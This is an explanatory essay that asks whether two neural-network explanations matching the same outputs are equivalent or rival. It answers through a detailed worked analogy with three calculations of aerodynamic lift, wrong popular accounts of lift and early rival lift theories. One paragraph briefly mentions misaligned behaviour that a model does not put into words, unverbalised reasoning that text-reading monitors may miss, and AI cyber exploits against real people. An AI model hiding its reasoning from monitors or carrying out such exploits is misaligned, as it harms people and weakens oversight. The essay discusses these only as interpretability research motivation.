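# When Two Explanations of a Neural Network Match Its Outputs: Equivalent Descriptions or Rival Mechanisms, Judged by the Case of Aerodynamic Lift

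## The question and the ideas it needs

Lift is the force that keeps an aircraft up. Some engineers explain it by the difference in air pressure between the top and bottom of the wing, some by the speed of the air around it, and some by the air that the wing turns downwards. People have argued for many years about which of these is the real explanation. According to NASA's teaching page *Bernoulli and Newton*, both main camps are right, because adding up the pressure over the whole body gives the same force as adding up the changes in air velocity around it. Some popular accounts of lift are wrong, but much of the dispute between the sound ones is about wording.

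People who study artificial neural networks, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, face what looks like a similar problem. Two researchers explain one behaviour of one network, and both explanations reproduce the network's outputs on every input that anyone has tested (an *output match*), but one says the network does A and the other says it does B. An output match cannot show whether A and B are two wordings of one fact, as with the wing, or different *mechanisms*, meaning different internal parts and steps by which the network turns inputs into outputs. If they are different mechanisms, at least one of the explanations is false.

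Explanations of this sort come from interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes out the network's steps beforehand. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that engineers design the rules of training, and training then adjusts billions of internal connections until the network can do the task. People cannot easily read the resulting connections. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch with the most ambitious aim. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a compiled program back into source code. An account that only gets the outputs right falls short of that aim.

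### Inside a small language model

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, carried out in *layers*, each working on the results of the layers before it. Its *weights* are numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the intermediate results of the arithmetic for a particular input.

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. Software first cuts the text into *tokens* (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer adds its result to that list. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the *residual stream*. They treat it as a shared line that carries results from each layer to later ones and does no processing itself. Each entry in the list is called a *channel*.

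MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate with attention layers. An MLP layer consists of *neurons*, each of which combines channels at a single token into one activation. An attention layer consists of *attention heads*, which carry information from one token to another. For token i, a head scores each token j up to and including i by multiplying a *query* computed from i by a *key* computed from j. It then turns the scores into shares Aᵢⱼ, which add up to one and determine how much the head takes from each token. The information it takes from token j is a *value*, vⱼ = Wᵥxⱼ, where xⱼ is the residual stream at j and Wᵥ is a matrix of weights. The head then adds Wₒ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ to the residual stream at i, where Wₒ is another matrix of weights.

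*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) provides a very small example of these ideas. The researchers trained transformers on Python code and forced nearly all of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections, which a person could hope to trace. One test task concerns quotation marks. A Python string can use single or double quotes, but the closing mark must match the opening one, which may be many tokens earlier.

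The network solves this in two steps. In the earliest MLP layer, one neuron, which Gao and colleagues call the quote detector, is positive on an opening quote of either kind. Another, the quote type classifier, is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The detector is about 1 at the opening quote and about 0 everywhere else, so the head attends almost entirely to the opening quote and copies a value of about +1 or −1 from there to the end of the string. A positive value makes a double quote the more likely next token, and a negative value makes it a single quote. The whole diagram has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 edges (nonzero weights between them).

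### Circuits and the experiments behind them

A diagram like that is a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Their evidence for this claim comes from experiments on the network's internals.

To *ablate* a component is to remove its contribution and see what changes. The experimenter has to replace the component's output with something, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists the usual choices: zero, the component's average output, a random value, or a value from a different input. The choice can matter. For example, the component may never output zero in normal operation, and the network can then fail for that reason alone.

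Gao and colleagues froze every node outside the circuit at its average over the training data, and the network still did the task to the accuracy they had set. When they instead ablated the circuit's few nodes and left the rest of the network intact, performance fell badly. Judged by this kind of ablation, the circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. For full confidence they would want some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which the experimenter swaps activations between inputs that are equivalent under the explanation.

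Ablation can show that a part matters, but *activation patching* can show more precisely what information the part carries. In an example for non-experts from *PatchLens* (2026), a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and on "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the Paris answer on the Colosseum prompt. If nothing changes, the information that separates the two prompts is elsewhere.

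Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention among the technique's other names. *Interchange intervention* suits cases where the aim is to test an explanation. The researcher first works out what the explanation predicts the swap will do, then compares that prediction with the result. In the quote network, for instance, swapping in a classifier value from a single-quoted string should change the closing quote from double to single.

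Gao and colleagues ran a closely related test on an ordinary, dense network. They had trained a sparse network alongside it, with maps that translate activations between the two. On a double-quoted prompt, they moved the sparse network's quote-type channel towards its single-quote value and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense network. The dense network's probability of a single quote rose steeply.

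Researchers call an explanation *faithful* in two senses, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the network give the same outputs (output match). Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate values that the explanation gives for each layer to be close to the network's actual activations at that layer, over a stated range of inputs. Later work has adopted the distinction, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) starts from it.

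The philosophical paper *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly argues that, for models of the natural world, "agreement in behaviour fixes nothing about agreement in structure". It describes two models that track a phenomenon equally well, though only one is organised as the phenomenon is. A scientist who has just one of them cannot tell from its success which one it is. Likewise, someone with a single explanation that matches a network's outputs well cannot tell from the match whether the network is organised as the explanation says. Tests of the network's internals help, but several of the usual ones still allow more than one explanation.

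### Equivalent, different-question and rival explanations

*Equivalent explanations* can be derived from the same underlying account, so no test could favour either. For example, suppose two friends check a restaurant bill, one adding it up dish by dish and the other person by person. They both work from the same receipt and get the same total.

The output of an attention layer in a neural network can be described in two equivalent ways. The standard description stacks the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues instead split the matrix into one block per head, multiply each head's result by its block, and add the products. With two heads, whose results are r₁ and r₂, the large matrix [W₁ W₂] times the stacked vector equals W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ by the rules of matrix multiplication. "The heads feed a joint mixing step" and "each head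 works independently" are therefore the same claim, even though they sound like opposed claims about the mechanism. Elhage and colleagues find the sum easier to think with, though the stacked version runs faster.

Other pairs of explanations answer different questions. A street lamp comes on at five because a sensor detects dusk, and also because the council wants the pavement lit. A network closes a string with a double quote because such strings nearly always ended that way in its training text, and also because a head in layer 10 copied the type of the opening quote. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation from the algorithm that achieves it and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Explanations at different levels of this scheme can usually all be true.

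The difference is sometimes harder to spot. Suppose one researcher reports that the quote network carries single and double quotes on separate channels, while another reports one signal for the presence of a quote and another for its type. On OpenAI's description of the circuit, both are right, although they seem to contradict each other, because they describe different points on one path. Separate channels carry the two kinds of quote into the MLP layer, and the layer outputs the signals for presence and type. If both researchers had been describing the values that the attention head receives, one of them would have been wrong.

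*Rival explanations* are explanations of the same thing, at the same level of detail, that make incompatible claims about the mechanism. Suppose one neighbour thinks a light sensor switches the street lamp on, and another thinks a timer does. Both predict the right hour all through December. At least one of them is mistaken, and they could test their explanations by covering the sensor at noon or waiting until June.

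Another task from Gao and colleagues has rival explanations of this kind. The network has to close a Python list with one square bracket, or with two if the list sits inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that it does something closer to averaging the open brackets than to counting them, which would be the natural guess. One head spreads its attention evenly over the whole context, so the signal for depth is roughly the number of open brackets divided by the number of tokens. A later head compares that signal with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Among ten tokens, one open bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so counting and averaging lead to the same output on lists of about that length. Among forty tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, so if the network averages, it should close a long nested list as though it were flat.

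Both the full network and the isolated circuit make that mistake. The error also varies with the strength of the depth signal, so it probably comes from the proposed mechanism rather than some unrelated problem with long lists. Dense networks of similar ability fail in the same way.

### What a wrong explanation costs

Good test results would have supported the counting account, but a certificate based on them would have been false for long lists. It also would not have covered an attack that Gao and colleagues devised from the averaging account. They put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list, and the network closed the list with two brackets. A mistaken explanation can also lead to a bad edit. If an engineer took the quote detector for a single-quote neuron and deleted it to stop the network from writing single quotes, the edit would disable the network's handling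 of both kinds of quote.

A misplaced bracket does little harm, but interpretability teams now spend more of their time on behaviour where an error would be serious. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a comparable shift at Anthropic, towards catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. One reason is that newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it out, so monitors who read the text may catch less. Anthropic's team has also had to investigate cyber exploits by AI systems, including Claude, against real people and systems. If an explanation fitted a model's recorded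 actions but named the wrong cause, developers would retrain the wrong thing. Neither team now makes complete explanations its main goal, but partial explanations can also be wrong.

The easiest first step for a researcher with two matching explanations is to check whether both concern the same behaviour, at the same point in the network and at the same level of detail. That check alone would have reconciled the two quote researchers. The next step is to try to derive both explanations from the same network, by algebra where possible, as with the attention heads. If the derivation succeeds, there is nothing left to test. If it fails, the two may be rivals, and the researcher has to intervene by finding an internal value for which they predict different results, changing it, and observing the output. The last step is to widen the conditions, with longer lists and stranger prompts, because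 two explanations can agree on every short list and differ on a long one.

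## One wing, three calculations of the same lift

Suppose a thin, flat wing is tilted five degrees in a steady wind of 50 metres per second. An engineer can calculate its lift from the pressure on its surface, from the speed of the air passing it, or from the momentum of the air flowing through an imaginary box around it. Each calculation gives about 840 newtons for every metre of wingspan, roughly the weight of an 86-kilogram person.

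### The wing and the air around it

Engineers usually start with a slice through the wing. They treat the wing as infinitely long, so that air flows over and under it but never sideways, and calculate the lift per metre of *span*, the tip-to-tip direction. The *chord*, c, is the straight line from the front (leading) edge to the rear (trailing) edge, here 1 metre long. The *angle of attack*, α, is the angle between the chord and the oncoming air, here 5 degrees (0.0873 radians). The air approaches at speed V = 50 m/s and has density ρ = 1.225 kg/m³, the standard value at sea level. Lift is the part of the force at right angles to the oncoming air, so it is not always vertical, according to *Bernoulli or Newton's Laws for Lift?* on the online physics reference HyperPhysics.

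For a thin wing at a small angle, a simplified account called thin-aerofoil theory provides a formula for the flow. The air speeds up above the wing and slows down below it. At a distance x behind the leading edge of a flat plate, the difference between the two speeds is

γ(x) = 2Vα √((c − x)/x).

The formula assumes that air leaves the trailing edge smoothly, a condition the next section discusses. Halfway along the chord, the square root equals 1 and the difference is 8.7 m/s, so the air passes at about 54.4 m/s above and 45.6 m/s below. Ten centimetres from the front, the difference is 26 m/s. At the leading edge, the formula gives an infinite difference, which no real wing has. The theory assumes that the wing disturbs the air only slightly, and that assumption fails there. The difference added up along the chord is still finite, and the lift depends only on that total.

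Engineers often quote lift as a *lift coefficient*, C_l = L/(½ρV²c), where L is the lift per metre of span. Dividing out size, speed and density lets them compare wings. In *The universal steady lift and drag theory*, Wu, Liu and Liu give the small-angle prediction as C_l = 2πα and plot it beside measurements on a common symmetrical aerofoil. For the wing here, 2π × 0.0873 is 0.548. Since ½ρV² is 1,531 pascals (newtons per square metre), the lift is 0.548 × 1,531 × 1, or 840 newtons per metre.

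### Adding up the pressure

Air pushes on every surface it touches. At sea level it pushes with about 101,000 pascals on both sides of the wing, and the lift comes from the small difference between the two sides. To find it, cut the chord into narrow strips, multiply the pressure difference on each strip by its width, and add up the results:

L = ∫₀ᶜ (p_below − p_above) dx.

Strictly, pressure pushes at right angles to the plate, and lift is at right angles to the wind. At five degrees this difference in direction changes the calculated lift by less than one per cent, and small-angle theory leaves it out.

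In thin-aerofoil theory, the pressure difference on this wing is about 1,600 pascals ten centimetres from the front, 930 a quarter of the way back, 530 at the middle and 310 at three quarters, and it falls to zero at the trailing edge. The front quarter of the wing provides 61% of the lift. Over the whole metre, the lift totals 840 newtons per metre of span, so the mean pressure difference is 840 pascals, less than one per cent of atmospheric pressure.

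Anyone who has the pressures can do this sum without knowing how the air moves. For wind tunnel tests, engineers drill small holes in the surface of a model wing, connect them to gauges and add up the readings.

### From air speed to pressure

Engineers who start from air speed need a rule that turns speeds into pressures. *Bernoulli's equation* provides one. Along a streamline, the path that air follows in a steady flow,

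p + ½ρu² = constant,

where u is the speed of the air. McCabe (2008), in *Explanation and discovery in aerodynamics*, derives it from the Euler equations, which are Newton's second law applied to a fluid without friction. The idea fits in a few lines. Air speeds up along its path only if the pressure behind it is higher than the pressure in front. For a small piece of air in a steady flow, mass times acceleration equals the net push, which gives ρu(du/ds) = −dp/ds, where s is distance along the path. The left side is also the rate at which ½ρu² changes with s. Whatever ½ρu² gains, p must lose, so their sum stays the same.

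McCabe warns against taking the equation to mean that fast air causes low pressure. The two go together, and neither has causal priority.

All the air here comes from the same uniform stream, so the constant is the same above and below the wing. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

p_below − p_above = ½ρ(u_above² − u_below²) = ρ × ½(u_above + u_below) × (u_above − u_below).

In thin-aerofoil theory the air above gains as much speed as the air below loses, so the two speeds average V. The pressure difference at each point is therefore ρVγ. At mid-chord this is 1.225 × 50 × 8.73, or about 530 pascals, the same value as in the pressure calculation.

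Adding this up along the chord gives L = ρV ∫γ dx. The integral has a name of its own, the *circulation*, written Γ. For any closed loop, the circulation is the air's velocity along the loop, summed over the loop's length:

Γ = ∮ u · dl.

Imagine a loop drawn tightly around the plate. Going backwards along the top, it runs with the air, so the speed there counts as positive. Coming forwards along the bottom, it runs against the air, so the speed there counts as negative. What remains is the speed difference, summed along the chord. For the flat plate the sum is πcVα, or 13.7 m²/s. Since the chord is 1 metre, the mean speed difference is 13.7 m/s. The lift is then

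L = ρVΓ = 1.225 × 50 × 13.7 ≈ 840 newtons per metre.

This formula is the *Kutta–Joukowski theorem*. According to the University of Sydney's *Kutta-Joukowsky Theorem* (2005), Kutta proved it in 1902 and Joukowski independently in 1906, and it applies to any closed body in a uniform stream. The formula has a minus sign in front in the Sydney notes, where anticlockwise circulation is positive. In the version above, clockwise circulation is positive, which is the direction that lifts a wing when air comes from the left.

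McCabe describes the flow as the sum of a uniform stream and a clockwise circular one. The circular part adds to the stream above the wing and subtracts from it below. Circulation does not mean that air travels in circles around the wing, since on this wing the air moves backwards on both sides, at an average of about 57 m/s above and 43 m/s below.

The circulation doesn't depend on the loop's size or shape, as long as the loop goes once around the wing and the air it passes through has no spin of its own. Olasek and Karczewski (2021), in *Velocity data-based determination of airfoil characteristics*, explain this with a simple vortex, in which air moves in circles around a centre. Its circulation is the speed multiplied by the circumference, 2πr. Around this wing, the circular part of the flow moves at about 22 centimetres per second at a distance of 10 metres and about 2 centimetres per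 second at 100 metres. The circumference grows by the same factor as the speed falls, so the circulation is 13.7 m²/s at both distances.

An engineer can therefore find the lift without touching the wing. Olasek and Karczewski put an aerofoil with a 10-centimetre chord in a wind tunnel, filled the air with fine oil droplets and lit them with a laser. Two cameras photographed the droplets twice, about 75 millionths of a second apart, and the distance each group of droplets moved gave the velocity of the air. The researchers summed the velocity around a loop and applied the theorem. Their lift values were within 5% of those from a reference simulation.

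Unlike the pressure sum, the velocity calculation relies on Bernoulli's equation, which in this form requires steady flow, constant density and negligible friction. McCabe says air can be treated as having constant density up to about 0.4 times the speed of sound, and 50 m/s is about 0.15 times the speed of sound. Friction does matter in the *boundary layer*, a thin layer of air next to the wing that slows to a standstill at the surface. Applying Bernoulli's equation right at the surface would give no lift, because the air there is at rest on both sides of the wing. The calculation therefore uses the speeds just outside the boundary layer, which works because, as McCabe explains, the pressure hardly changes across the layer.

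The Kutta–Joukowski theorem is also derived for air without friction. According to *Finite domain viscous correction to the Kutta-Joukowski Theorem in incompressible flow*, it has still proved applicable to real air when the flow follows the wing's surface and friction is weak compared with the air's inertia.

### Momentum through a box

The last calculation applies Newton's second law to the air inside an imaginary box, called a *control volume*, drawn around the wing at some distance from it. Momentum is mass times velocity. In a steady flow the total momentum in the box never changes, so the total force on the air inside must equal the momentum that flows out each second minus the momentum that flows in.

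Two vertical forces act on that air. The wing pushes it down with a force equal to the lift, L. The air outside the box also presses on the top and bottom faces. Since the pressure is higher below the wing than above it, this gives a net upward push, P. What remains is a net downward force, which turns the flow downwards. If M is the downward momentum that the air gains each second on its way through the box, then L − P = M, or

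L = M + P.

*F9*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, contains the general proof. It draws the control volume with a dent in its surface and places the wing in the dent, so the wing is outside the volume of air. A narrow cut connects the dent to the outer faces. The two sides of the cut have the same flow and face opposite ways, so their contributions cancel. The force on the wing then depends only on the flow at the outer faces.

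Three students in an MIT course asked why momentum flow should be added to a pressure force. In the follow-up notes, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture F9 Mud*, the lecturer replies that he would instead say the net momentum flowing out balances the forces on the air.

The sizes of M and P depend on the box. Well away from the wing, the flow looks like the uniform stream plus a single vortex of circulation Γ. Put the vortex at the centre of a box that extends a distance a in front and behind, and a distance b above and below. Let x be the distance downstream of the vortex and y the height above it. The vortex adds these velocities to the stream:

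- horizontal: u′ = Γy / 2π(x² + y²)
- vertical: v′ = −Γx / 2π(x² + y²)

In front of the wing x is negative, so the air there moves upwards. Behind the wing it moves downwards. Each second, a mass ρV of air crosses every square metre of the front and back faces. The downward momentum that leaves through the back each second is

ρV ∫ Γa / 2π(a² + y²) dy = (ρVΓ/π) arctan(b/a),

where the integral runs from y = −b to y = b. Air enters through the front with the same amount of upward momentum, which it also has to lose. Together,

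M = (2/π) arctan(b/a) × ρVΓ.

On the top and bottom faces, Bernoulli's equation turns the extra speed u′ into a pressure change of −ρVu′. The pressure is lower than normal on the top face and higher than normal on the bottom one. Adding up both faces gives

P = (2/π) arctan(a/b) × ρVΓ.

The remaining terms, which contain products of u′ and v′, cancel by symmetry. The angles arctan(b/a) and arctan(a/b) are the two smaller angles of a right-angled triangle, so they add up to 90 degrees, or π/2. Therefore M + P = ρVΓ for any box, which is the Kutta–Joukowski result again.

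With a square box 20 metres on each side and a 50 m/s wind, the air leaving through the back face sinks at an average of only 17 centimetres per second. For each metre of span, 1,225 kilograms of air cross that face every second, carrying downward momentum out of the box at a rate of 210 newtons. The rising air at the front accounts for another 210. On the top and bottom faces, the pressure differs from normal by an average of 10.5 pascals, about the pressure under a one-millimetre layer of water, which gives 210 newtons on each face. The four contributions add up to 840 newtons. HyperPhysics mentions that the downward force is hard to measure because it is spread through the air behind the wing, which is consistent with the slow sinking here.

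Other boxes divide the same 840 newtons differently:

| Shape of the box | Momentum, M | Pressure, P |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as long as it is tall | 53 N (6%) | 786 N (94%) |
| Twice as long as it is tall | 248 N (30%) | 592 N (70%) |
| Square | 420 N (50%) | 420 N (50%) |
| Twice as tall as it is long | 592 N (70%) | 248 N (30%) |
| Ten times as tall as it is long | 786 N (94%) | 53 N (6%) |

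drela (2004), in *Bernoulli's equation*, a post on a model-flying forum, gives the two limits as well as the square. In an infinitely long box of finite height, all of the lift appears as pressure. In an infinitely tall box of finite length, all of it appears as momentum. The formula also holds up well close to a real wing shape. In a simulation of a symmetrical aerofoil at five degrees, a box 1.96 chords long and 0.96 chords high gives a momentum share of 29%, as the formula predicts. In a tighter box, 1.44 chords by 0.44, the simulated share is 17% and the formula gives 19%, probably because the flow so near the wing no longer resembles that of a single vortex in the middle.

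How much of a wing's lift is due to pressure, and how much to air thrown downwards, depends on the box chosen for the calculation. One engineer could report that lift is 94% momentum and another that it is 94% pressure, and both could be right about the same wing at the same moment if they used different boxes.

Drela explains why a cruising aeroplane does not make the whole atmosphere sink. An aeroplane at 30,000 feet slightly raises the pressure over many square miles of ground, and the extra force on the ground adds up to the aeroplane's lift. The ground pushes the air up as hard as the aeroplane pushes it down, so the atmosphere as a whole gains no vertical momentum. The MIT follow-up notes treat the same case with a box whose bottom face lies on the ground and whose other faces are far away. The momentum term is then zero, and the pressure on the ground accounts for all of the lift.

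One of the two terms can point in the opposite direction to their sum. *Revealing the mechanism and scaling laws behind equilibrium altitudes* (2023) concerns underwater wings, called hydrofoils, that swing up and down like a fish's tail. In the simulations, the foil's wake bent upwards, and the momentum of that wake, considered alone, implies a downward force on the foil. But the pressure term on the box was upward and larger, so the part of the lift due to the wake was upward.

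### Why the three results must agree

The aerospace engineer Jean-Jacques Chattot endorsed both the pressure and momentum descriptions of lift in Science News' *Letters*. The two are more closely connected than independent correct descriptions, such as those of a person's height and eye colour.

The connection is easiest to see through the *momentum flux*, which *Magnus and Other Forces on Vortices in Superfluids and Superconductors* uses to derive the lift on a wing before turning to a different problem. Air can transfer momentum across a surface by carrying it through or by pushing on the air on the other side. The momentum flux is the sum of these two contributions, a velocity term and a pressure term. In a steady flow, Newton's second law requires the total momentum flux out of any region containing only air to be zero.

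If one box surrounds the wing and a larger box surrounds the first, only air lies between them, so the total flux through each box must be the same. This is why the shape of the box never affected the total. The inner box can shrink until it fits the wing exactly. No air flows through the wing's surface, so the velocity term disappears, leaving only pressure and a little friction, which contributes almost nothing to lift. Adding up the pressure on the wing is therefore a momentum calculation with the smallest possible box.

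The velocity calculation fits in the same way. The Magnus derivation uses Bernoulli's equation to replace the pressure in the momentum flux with a term in the speed. Every term is then written in velocity, and summing around the wing gives a lift proportional to the circulation times the speed of the stream.

McCabe derives Bernoulli's equation from Newton's second law alone for a steady, frictionless flow of constant density. In such a flow, the two are therefore not separate principles that happen to give the same lift, even though NASA describes Newton's laws as statements about the conservation of momentum and says that Bernoulli's equation comes from the conservation of energy.

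All three calculations are thus theorems about one *flow field*, the velocity and pressure of the air at every point. As long as the conditions hold, they must give the same lift after any change to the wing or the air, so there is no need to test each case. If the wing tilts to six degrees, all three give 1,008 newtons per metre. If the wind doubles to 100 m/s, the speed difference and the circulation double, the pressure differences quadruple, and all three give about 3,360. In air half as dense, the speeds and the circulation stay the same, but each cubic metre of air carries half the momentum and the pressure differences halve, so all three give 420.

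For the same reason, the agreement is not evidence that the flow field is right. At 20 degrees and the original speed, thin-aerofoil theory predicts about 3,360 newtons per metre, and all three calculations reproduce that figure from the theory's flow. A real wing would produce far less. Olasek and Karczewski found that their aerofoil's lift dropped suddenly beyond 11 or 12 degrees, when the air stopped following its upper surface. With the real flow field as input, the surface forces and the momentum balance would agree on the lower figure, but Bernoulli's equation would no longer be reliable in the turbulent air behind the wing.

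Matching on a single number is much weaker. The rule "lift is 168 newtons per degree" also gives 840 newtons at five degrees. At 50 m/s it matches the theory at every other small angle too, so even a long series of small-angle tests at that speed would not show that the rule is wrong. Because it leaves out speed, it still gives 840 newtons at 100 m/s and five degrees, a quarter of the right answer.

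Two complete and physically sensible accounts can also give the same lift and still conflict. Suppose an engineer can measure only the total lift of a hidden wing. One colleague believes the wing is the flat plate tilted at five degrees. Another believes it is level but gently arched, 4.4 centimetres higher in the middle than at its edges. In thin-aerofoil theory both wings produce 840 newtons per metre, with the same circulation, and their lifts remain equal if the wind speed or air density changes. But the front quarter of the flat plate carries 61% of its lift, while the front quarter of the arched plate carries only 20%. The lift acts as though concentrated a quarter of the way back on the flat plate and halfway back on the arched one. If the engineer hung the wing on a hinge at its midpoint, the flat plate would swing nose-up and the arched one would stay level.

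No such experiment could distinguish the pressure account of the flat plate from the momentum account, because both describe the same flow. Two explanations of a neural network that match its outputs could be equivalent descriptions, like these two accounts, or rival mechanisms.

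## Lift explanations that really do disagree

The three calculations agree because they describe the same flow, but some arguments about lift are about more than wording. Some popular explanations are false, and some true ones leave out an important step. Specialists also disagreed in the early twentieth century about what the flow around a wing looks like, and since 2022 they have disagreed about what determines its circulation.

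### Popular explanations that are wrong

In the best-known false explanation of lift, usually called *equal transit time*, air that parts at the front of the wing must reach the trailing edge at the same moment. The upper surface is more curved, so the air going over it has further to travel and must go faster. By Bernoulli's equation, the pressure above the wing is then lower.

The middle step of the explanation is wrong. The two streams don't meet again, and no law of physics makes them. Holger Babinsky, an engineer at Cambridge, filmed pulses of smoke passing a wing, and the smoke above reached the trailing edge well before the smoke below. On the flat plate of the previous section, air takes about 20 milliseconds to cross, and the air just above arrives about 5 milliseconds, or a quarter of the chord, ahead of the air just below.

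The longer-path explanation also predicts too little lift. On a typical light aeroplane, the path over the top of the wing is only about 2% longer. At 50 m/s, that would raise the speed of the air above the wing to 51 m/s and give 62 newtons of lift per square metre, whereas the flat plate produces 840. The upper path would have to be about 50% longer to hold up a light aeroplane of 1,100 kilograms with 16 square metres of wing, flying slowly at 29 m/s.

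If equal transit time explained lift, a flat plate would produce none, because the paths above and below it are equally long. The same would be true of the symmetrical wings on many aerobatic aircraft. McCabe adds that no aeroplane could fly upside down if lift came only from the difference between the two surfaces. But equal transit time does give the correct direction of the force for an ordinary wing the right way up, so checking only the direction would not reveal the error.

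The *skipping stone* explanation treats the air as a hail of pellets that strike the underside of the wing and push it up, much as water pushes up a flat stone. Wings do deflect air downwards, and Newton's laws do apply. But the pellets account for very little of the force. A mass ρVc sin α of air would strike the plate each second (per metre of span) and lose a speed V sin α towards it, which gives a force of

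ρV²c sin²α = 23 newtons.

Even if the pellets bounced, the force would only double. The momentum calculation reaches 840 newtons because it includes all the air that the wing turns, both above and below it. Pilots can also cut lift sharply by raising *spoilers*, which are panels on top of the wing, where no pellet would hit.

Singh, Raja and Janardhan (2018), in *Clearing certain misconception in the common explanations of the aerodynamic lift*, raise two further objections to the pellet explanation. Its predicted force grows with the square of the angle of attack, while measured lift grows in proportion to the angle. An arched wing can also produce lift at zero angle, when its flat underside deflects no air.

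A third popular account compares the wing's upper surface to one side of a narrowing pipe, known as a Venturi tube. Air in a pipe speeds up at the narrow part because it has no other way through. A wing has no second wall above it, so the air can also move up.

Singh and colleagues nevertheless propose an account of this kind for wings at zero angle of attack. They imagine a ceiling at some height above the wing and calculate how much the air must speed up to squeeze under it. The theory doesn't determine the height, so they work it out from the measured lift of ten aerofoils. The heights range from 0.39 to 0.68 of the chord, with a mean of 0.49. Using that mean, they calculate a lift coefficient of 0.389 for another aerofoil, close to the measured 0.404.

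But the same mean height gives about 40% too much lift for one of the original ten aerofoils and about a quarter too little for another. The calculation matched all ten because the ceiling had been adjusted for each one until the answer was right. Circulation theory gives the lift of an arched wing at zero angle without a ceiling, though Singh and colleagues object that it does not explain how the circulation starts in that case.

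### What Bernoulli's equation leaves out

The equal transit time explanation is right that the air above the wing is faster and the pressure there is lower. But its claim that air separated at the leading edge meets again at the trailing edge is false. Without that claim, the higher speed is unexplained, because Bernoulli's equation needs the speeds as input.

An explanation that starts from the downward turning of the air has a similar gap, because it leaves out why the air above the wing follows the surface down. McCabe explains that slightly higher pressure further out pushes the air towards the surface, and that no attraction holds it there. So an explanation that begins with momentum also needs pressure.

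McCabe denies that either pressure or speed comes first, so on that view choosing one as the cause of the other can't settle the disagreement. Doug McLean, a former Boeing aerodynamicist, makes a similar argument in the textbook *Understanding Aerodynamics* (2012). Pressure differences make the air speed up, slow down and change direction, but they exist only because the air has inertia and resists those changes as it passes the wing. The pressure differences and the changes in the air's motion sustain each other.

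The mathematics has the same structure when the density of the air is constant. In *Gauss Principle in Incompressible Flow*, Duraisamy (2025) starts from the velocity of the air everywhere at one instant. The air must not pile up anywhere or pass through the wing, and only one pattern of pressure differences can ensure this. Those differences exist at the same instant as the velocity, not after it, and they determine how the velocity changes.

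This gap largely explains why people claim that nobody understands flight. In a 2020 *Scientific American* article headlined "No One Can Explain Why Planes Stay in the Air", Ed Regis argued that the explanations from Bernoulli's equation and from Newton's laws are each incomplete. He was not fully satisfied by McLean's account either.

Engineers can still calculate lift using the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a fluid with friction. Genz (2025), in *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory*, points out that mathematicians had not proved that these equations always have smooth solutions in three dimensions, and concludes that any concept in flight physics is open to challenge. But Genz also notes that researchers have measured average lift and drag thoroughly, and that simulations usually come fairly close. Regis complained that lift lacks a short and complete causal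 explanation, not that engineers can't predict the force.

### Circulation against discontinuity

Early aerodynamicists had a different kind of disagreement, over two incompatible descriptions of the air around a wing. The sociologist David Bloor describes the dispute in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011).

In 1876 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published a calculation of the force on a tilted plate. Rayleigh assumed that the air breaks away at both edges and leaves a pocket of still air behind the plate. The speed jumps at the border of the pocket, so this became known as the discontinuity theory. It gives a force at right angles to the plate of

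F = ρV²c × π sin α / (4 + π sin α).

Cambridge-trained mathematicians and physicists, some of whom advised the British government on aeronautics, took this theory seriously and distrusted circulation. In Germany, Ludwig Prandtl's group at Göttingen built its work on circulation. For one metre of the plate's span at five degrees, the two theories predict:

| | Circulation theory | Discontinuity theory |
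|---|---|---|
| Lift | 840 N | 195 N |
| Drag, apart from friction | none | 17 N |
| Pressure on the upper surface | below normal | normal |

At small angles, the discontinuity theory gives only a quarter of the lift. Pressure measurements test the theory more directly. In Rayleigh's picture, the air above the wing is still and at normal pressure, so all the lift comes from raised pressure underneath. But measurements through holes in model wings showed strong suction on top. In the 1920s, L. W. Bryant and D. H. Williams of Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured the velocity of the air along loops around a wing and found that the circulation agreed with the lift.

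The British critics nevertheless had a good objection. A theorem of Lord Kelvin's implies that if frictionless air starts with no circulation around a loop that moves with it, none ever develops there. Circulation theory treated the air as frictionless, so it did not explain where the circulation came from. *A Response to "Application of Gauss's Principle to the Classical Airfoil Lift Problem"* (Taha, 2026) reports that the Cambridge engineer Richard Southwell was still complaining in 1930 that the theory assumed circulation "theologically".

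Rayleigh's theory was wrong about wings in normal flight. But air does break away from a stalled wing or a blunt body, and aerodynamicists still model such flows with a region of still air, as Rayleigh did.

### What sets the circulation

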